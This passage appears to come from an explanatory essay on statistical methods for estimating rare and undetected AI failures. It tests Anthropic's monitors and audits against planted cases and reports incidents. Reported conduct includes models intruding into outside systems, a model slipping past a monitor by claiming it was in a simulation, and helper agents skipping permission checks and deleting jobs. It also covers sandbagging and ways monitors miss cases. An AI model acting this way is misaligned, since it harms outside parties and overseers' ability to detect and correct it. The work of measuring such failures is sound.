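If the copy gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 equals the original rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would probably have produced no harmful ones. In the experiments, weighting the copy's answers this way matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

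Angell and colleagues also found that two models with equal error rates on a single attempt differed over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. Over 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 19%. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among unseen paraphrases from a sample of others, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the sample, which made this much easier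 than forecasting for real use.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on an AI judge to recognize harm. Evaluators outside the company usually have only the model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate points on the exceedance curve from answers alone. They send a batch of random prompts, keep those that produced the most severe answers, try similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent the worst thousandth of the original mix.

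With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. But the prompts were strings of word fragments that their program had generated from another model's vocabulary. The researchers caution that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

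Failures can be easier to find when they cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models thousands of versions of the same arithmetic problems with different names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values led to failures and tested those more often, which took up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. Of two models that both scored above 99.9%, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. However, the method needs a few failures to learn from, so the study left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare.

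### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody can find

Importance sampling can count only the failures it produces. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods without this limit. They define *low-probability estimation* as estimating how often a model will produce a certain kind of output on a specified mix of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce it.

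A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input into a string of digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but anyone can estimate that string's probability by treating the output as random. If something similar works for language models, an evaluator might be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without triggering one.

Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs on tiny models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular word fragment as its next output, which happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. One method split the model's internal activations on each input into two parts and recombined parts from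 different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that can handle zeros, and importance sampling did worse than the recombination method.

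The recombination method tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another. Their method performed better or nearly as well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while the recombination method performed better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. For a catastrophic failure, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

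### Training a model to be predictable

Even a good forecasting method does badly if the sample lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

One proposal is to train the model so that its risks are easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. The training repeatedly splits a collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, forecasts the large set's highest risks from the small set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. This could backfire, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of failure rose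 from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the training therefore applies only the adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the new training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error less than sixfold. The new training also made the worst leak far less likely.

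The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a game where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and must avoid traps in a few of the layouts, the squared error fell 14-fold, about as much as with ordinary training for higher rewards. A version that changes the model as little as possible roughly halved the forecast error on both passwords and toxic prompts.

Training against a measure of risk can make the measure less reliable, much as penalizing a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to risk. The password score was based only on the first word fragment of each reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none. But all their tests used kinds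 of prompt that had also appeared in training, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters.

### When the sample does not resemble real use

All of these methods will miss a new kind of failure if nothing in the sample hints at it. If one query in 10,000 is of a type that a model handles disastrously, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, and its ten highest scores will reflect only the ordinary risks. Anthropic's audits before the four intrusions did not include the kind of hacking exercise that led to the intrusions, so extending a line through the audit scores would not have helped.

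Developers can reduce this problem by sampling test cases from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations with one model, removed the last reply, and had the next model write a new one. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, the predicted rates were usually within a factor of five of the rates users later encountered. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. In that case, the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software.

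That method is less reliable when the operational profile changes. Old conversations contain no requests that depend on a new tool, and users may give a more capable model different work. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but they note that this would still miss dangers that old conversations don't trigger.

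Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

Realistic samples would not expose a model that misbehaves only on some rare signal. Without the signal, its chance of misbehaving could be almost zero on every query, so the danger would not show up even in the highest scores. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output across that distribution. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and for models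 vastly larger than the four-layer ones they used to test their methods.

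## Measuring the failures that go unseen

Every method for forecasting severe failures needs a person or program that recognizes failures. In the worked example, people notice 90% of ordinary errors in the first year and 50% in the second. A real company knows how many errors its staff noticed but has to estimate how many they missed. Ecologists and software engineers have methods for this, which they use to estimate the number of uncaught fish or undetected bugs.

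### Planting known failures

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM, who later co-wrote the paper that reprints Adams's figures, proposed adding known bugs to a program before testing it. If testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, they are probably finding about 80% of the real ones too. If they have found 20 real bugs, the program probably started with about 25, and five remain. In general:

> estimated real failures = real failures found × failures planted / planted failures found

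Testers can estimate how many bugs a program has by planting extra ones and measuring the share they find, but only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose testers find 90% of the planted bugs but only 30% of the real ones. After finding 27 real bugs, they will estimate a total of 30, when there are 90. Underestimates like this are likely, because people can plant only the kinds of bug they have thought of.

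Anthropic has tried this on the AI monitor that reads records of its models' work inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic published how many known cases the monitor flagged:

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| Records of models attempting a secret side task | 97% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
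| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Real internal records of reckless or risky behavior | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy a human tester devised | About 0% |

The estimated detection probability ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on what Anthropic planted. The 32% estimate is probably too low, because in practice the monitor checks a long record many times along the way. The 0% estimate is for a strategy from a METR employee who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic doubts that its models would find that strategy unaided.

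The seven real records most closely resemble real failures, but seven cases are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. Someone had also already noticed all seven, so they may be easier to detect than the failures nobody has found.

After the intrusions into outside systems, Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of the first three cases. The monitors, which read models' reasoning, flagged two cases but missed the most worrying one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that nobody was being harmed. Developers should therefore measure the detection rate for severe failures separately, since an average over all failures could hide a miss like this.

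A failure that the monitor flags can also go unseen, because people read only a small share of the flagged records. In April the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, far more than people could read. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags, and researchers read about 50 records a week. When Anthropic planted five records in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. But it had not passed on two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged both. According to thezvi, in tests that Anthropic published in August, the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but lost most of the true alarms in two cases.

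The company should plant test cases at the beginning of the process and count how many reach a person who understands what they are. It should repeat the count as use grows, because the share of records people read can fall even if they are just as careful. If the models do ten times as much work and researchers still read 50 records a week, that share falls to a tenth of what it was.

Anthropic has also tested its alignment audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether the audits caught them. They did in the first three of four exercises. In the fourth, the model put flaws into code only after people had used it in several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed it. The monitor for everyday work did detect the harmful behavior, so the two checks miss different failures.

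### Comparing two ways of finding failures

With two different checks, we can estimate how many failures both missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If 30% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and one version is named after C. G. Johannes Petersen, a Danish biologist who marked plaice in the 1890s. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Laboratories applied it to reviewers independently checking the same software design.

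Suppose that an AI company's monitor finds 40 failures, its customers report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The customers reported 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they are equally likely to report any failure, their 30 reports are also 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

> estimated total = found by the monitor × reported by customers / found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different failures out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 remain unseen. Because only 12 failures appear on both lists, the total could plausibly be between about 65 and 130, even if the estimate's assumptions hold.

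The central assumption is that the two ways of finding failures are independent. If the company had another 900 failures that neither the monitor nor the customers could see, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100. The estimate is also too low when some failures are easier for both to find. It can be too high if the two specialize, such as when the monitor finds mainly bad code and customers report mainly rude answers.

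Two AI monitors make a poor pair for this reason. In the study of AI judges by Hossain and colleagues, one strong judge shared about 60% of its errors with another. Suppose there are 100 failures, two monitors each miss 30, and 60% of those misses are shared. Each monitor finds 70, and both find 58. Together they find 82. The formula estimates a total of about 84, which leaves only two or three unseen failures, when there are actually 18.

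It is better to combine checks that fail for unrelated reasons. One check could examine a model's reasoning while another compares the database before and after the task, as Khurdi did. A convincing explanation might get past the first check, but it would not change the result of the second.

Anthropic has some of the data needed for such an estimate. People often found the seven real records in the table without the monitor's help, so the monitor's five flags are a rough measure of overlap. The monitor's pipeline also found several cases of dishonesty that nobody else had detected. But in its April account of monitoring, Anthropic does not say how many real failures each source found, or how many both found. With those three numbers, outsiders could make a first estimate of the total.

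### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Even a company that finds most of its failures may want to know how likely the next one is to be unlike any it has seen. Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate the chance of something new while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. I. J. Good, who had been Turing's statistical assistant, published it in 1953, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. The *Good-Turing estimate* is:

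> chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / failures recorded

This is because any failure in the record can be treated as if it had just happened. It would be new only if no other failure in the record had the same type. The share of failures that meet this condition is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

Suppose an invoice agent makes 200 recorded errors in its first year, including 14 of types that occur only once. The chance that the next error is of a new type is about 7%. In the second year it makes 100 errors, including 20 of types that occur only once, so the chance rises to 20%. The agent makes half as many errors, but the next one is almost three times as likely to be of a new type.

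In 2018 Marcel Böhme applied this kind of estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds random inputs to software to find bugs. In AI research, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the same kind of estimate to argue that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities will invent certain kinds of fact at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data.

The estimate depends on how finely failures are divided into types. It is 100% if Anthropic counts its four intrusions as four types, and zero if it counts them all as "attacked an outside system through an open connection". A company therefore has to set its categories in advance and keep them the same from year to year. The estimate also assumes that failures occur independently, so 700 agents joining one attack should count once. It covers only the kinds of failure that somebody would notice, and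 it does not measure how much harm a new kind would do.

This reasoning can be useful even without a number. Anthropic repeatedly found that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to the program that assigns rewards. thezvi quotes the company admitting that it had believed almost all the sources of this problem were gone before it found more. When each search finds a new source, the next will probably find another, so thezvi treats Anthropic's figures for the problem as lower bounds.

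### How long failures stay hidden, and who finds them

A company can learn a lot by recording when each failure happened and when and how somebody discovered it. The earliest of the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that this intrusion had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth intrusion happened in January and was discovered about seven months later, in August, because staff were gathering records for METR.

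None of the four discoveries came from a monitor that raised an alarm at the time. This is more worrying than the number of intrusions, because it suggests Anthropic would also have been slow to discover others.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes another failure that became known only through the damage it did. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and the monitor covered none of them. One helper deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the helpers had done something less noticeable, the failure might still be unknown.

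*Discovery lag*, the time from a failure to its discovery, differs from the time a company takes to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one case of unauthorized access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

The average lag between a failure and its discovery looks too short when many failures are recent, because a failure from last month can only be in the record if somebody found it within a month. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that have not yet led to a claim, and they correct for it using past delays. If half of a company's failures have usually been found within three months, ten known failures from three months ago suggest a true number of about twenty. The correction doesn't help with failures that are never found.

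The share of failures that outsiders find, or that staff find by accident, helps check the company's own monitoring. If that share rises while the total falls, the monitoring may be getting worse. But the share can also rise because the company invites more outsiders to look for failures.

### What the logs cover

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractor staff who rated answers from Anthropic's models used those models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. So for eleven months, this work would have produced no recorded flags, no matter what people asked.

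Anthropic had kept many of the exchanges and later searched them with another Claude model. The search found no sign of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged exchanges that did not come from deliberate testing. That is reassuring about this case, and it shows that records are worth keeping even if nobody reads them at the time.

Monitoring often covers only a sample of the logs. In August Anthropic's more thorough monitor, which reads requests as well as replies, read 25% of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents. It read only 0.2% of other internal work that used tools through the programming interface, unless another monitor had already flagged it. If evidence of a failure appears in *k* steps, and the monitor reads each step with probability *s*, then:

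> chance that the monitor reads at least one of them = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a failure has ten such steps, the chance of sampling at least one is 94% at a sampling rate of 25% but 2% at a rate of 0.2%. To get the chance of detecting the failure, the company must multiply this by the chance that the monitor recognizes it and the second stage passes it on. If agents move from the closely watched kind of work to the rarely sampled kind, the number of detected failures will fall sharply for that reason alone.

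Wider monitoring raises the number of recorded failures, even if models behave no worse. Anthropic should expect such a rise because it responded to the intrusions by extending its monitoring to most other work that agents do inside the company. Readers can tell whether the rise comes from wider monitoring or worse behavior only if Anthropic publishes the share of work it monitors alongside the number of failures.

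Coverage also affects comparisons between tests and real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of tests and 0.8% of real tasks. If graders catch every case in the tests but monitors catch only a quarter of the cases in real use, both observed rates are 0.2%, and the tests seem to have predicted real behavior. A developer should divide each observed rate by its estimated detection probability before comparing them.

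### What developers publish

AI developers report most of their safety tests in the system cards that come with new models. Anthropic also publishes company-wide risk reports, which cover its safeguards as well as its models, including models it runs only internally (*Risk Report*, February 2026). The August 2026 edition has an appendix on monitoring, with sections on how well the monitors performed in tests and on their limitations.

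These reports contain more about detection than a system card usually does, including results for planted cases, sampling rates and detailed accounts of mistakes. Anthropic leaves some of the monitor's weaknesses out of the public version so that future models can't learn about them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious those weaknesses are. Accounts of single mistakes also don't show how common mistakes are. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to publish a complete timeline of the intrusions. A table of all serious failures, showing when each happened and when and how it was discovered, would be even more useful.

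Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a Norwegian research center's review. The reviewers compared how open and checkable that system card was with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on private test methods, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. The same was true across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions in training data, although it had stopped giving some of those details.

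The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also got worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula's sharpest criticism in the review is that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula also says OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable declines. Even after a sevenfold rise, the rate of compromised tasks could still be very small, so the two rates matter as much as the ratio.

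Simula also reports that Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. An outside tester who did not know about it could underestimate what the model can do when the safeguard is off.

Cheema found that confusing wording and incomplete results made it hard to tell how common evaluation awareness was in Claude Mythos 5.2, a separate question from its effect on the model's behavior.

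### Matching each cause to a statistic

No single statistic covers every way in which the observed error rate and catastrophic risk can move apart.

| Cause | What the observed error rate does | Statistic that moves | How that statistic can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growing use** | Falls or stays level | Number of tasks, sorted by the system's access and authority | Easy, harmless tasks swell the total, and one long task may replace many short ones |
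| **Greater severity** | Can fall while each failure does more harm | Number of failures above each level of harm | The worst failures are too few to count, and scores may measure how wrong an answer is instead of the harm it does |
| **Clustering** | Keeps the same average, and looks low in quiet periods | Share of users affected on the worst day | A shared fault leaves no trace until something triggers it |
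| **Weaker review** | Falls faster than the system improves | Share of planted failures that reviewers catch | Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones |
| **Training pressure** | Falls on the measure that developers train against | Difference between that measure and one kept out of training | Developers wear out the separate measure by using it to choose between models |
| **Behavior under test** | Falls in tests if the model behaves better there, and rises if it sandbags | Difference between tests and real use | Monitors may miss failures in real use, and users may never ask for the abilities a model hides |

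In the two-year example, the observed error rate falls 18-fold. The company can partly correct this figure with little effort by planting 1,000 ordinary errors each year and counting how many its staff catch. Suppose they catch about 900 in the first year and 500 in the second. Staff also notice 450,000 real errors in the first year and 2.5 million in the second. Dividing these counts by the catch rates of 90% and 50% gives true totals of about 500,000 and 5 million. The error rate per task has therefore fallen only tenfold, and the number of errors has risen tenfold.

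The clearest warning in the example is the 100-fold rise in the number of tasks, which the company can see in its billing records without estimating anything. The company would need a specific reason to believe that the catastrophic rate per task had fallen by the same factor.

Counting severe failures would help much less. The ratio of catastrophic failures to ordinary errors doubles from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2.5 million, but the company should expect only 0.1 catastrophic failures in the first year and two in the second. There is a 14% chance that the second year has none. If staff would recognize only half of them, the chance that they notice none that year rises to 37%. The company would learn more by counting precursors, such as cases where its agent accepted forged details but a bank stopped the payment.

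The example includes no training against a monitor and no model that recognizes tests, so the statistics in the table's last two rows should not change. If they did, the company would have reason to doubt its other figures, including the catch rate for planted errors, because a model that recognizes tests may also recognize planted errors.

The example also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that catastrophic failures come in batches of 20, each with a single shared cause. The expected number in the second year is still two, which now means one batch every ten years at this level of use. The chance of any catastrophe in the second year drops from 86% to about 10%, so the company will probably see none that year.
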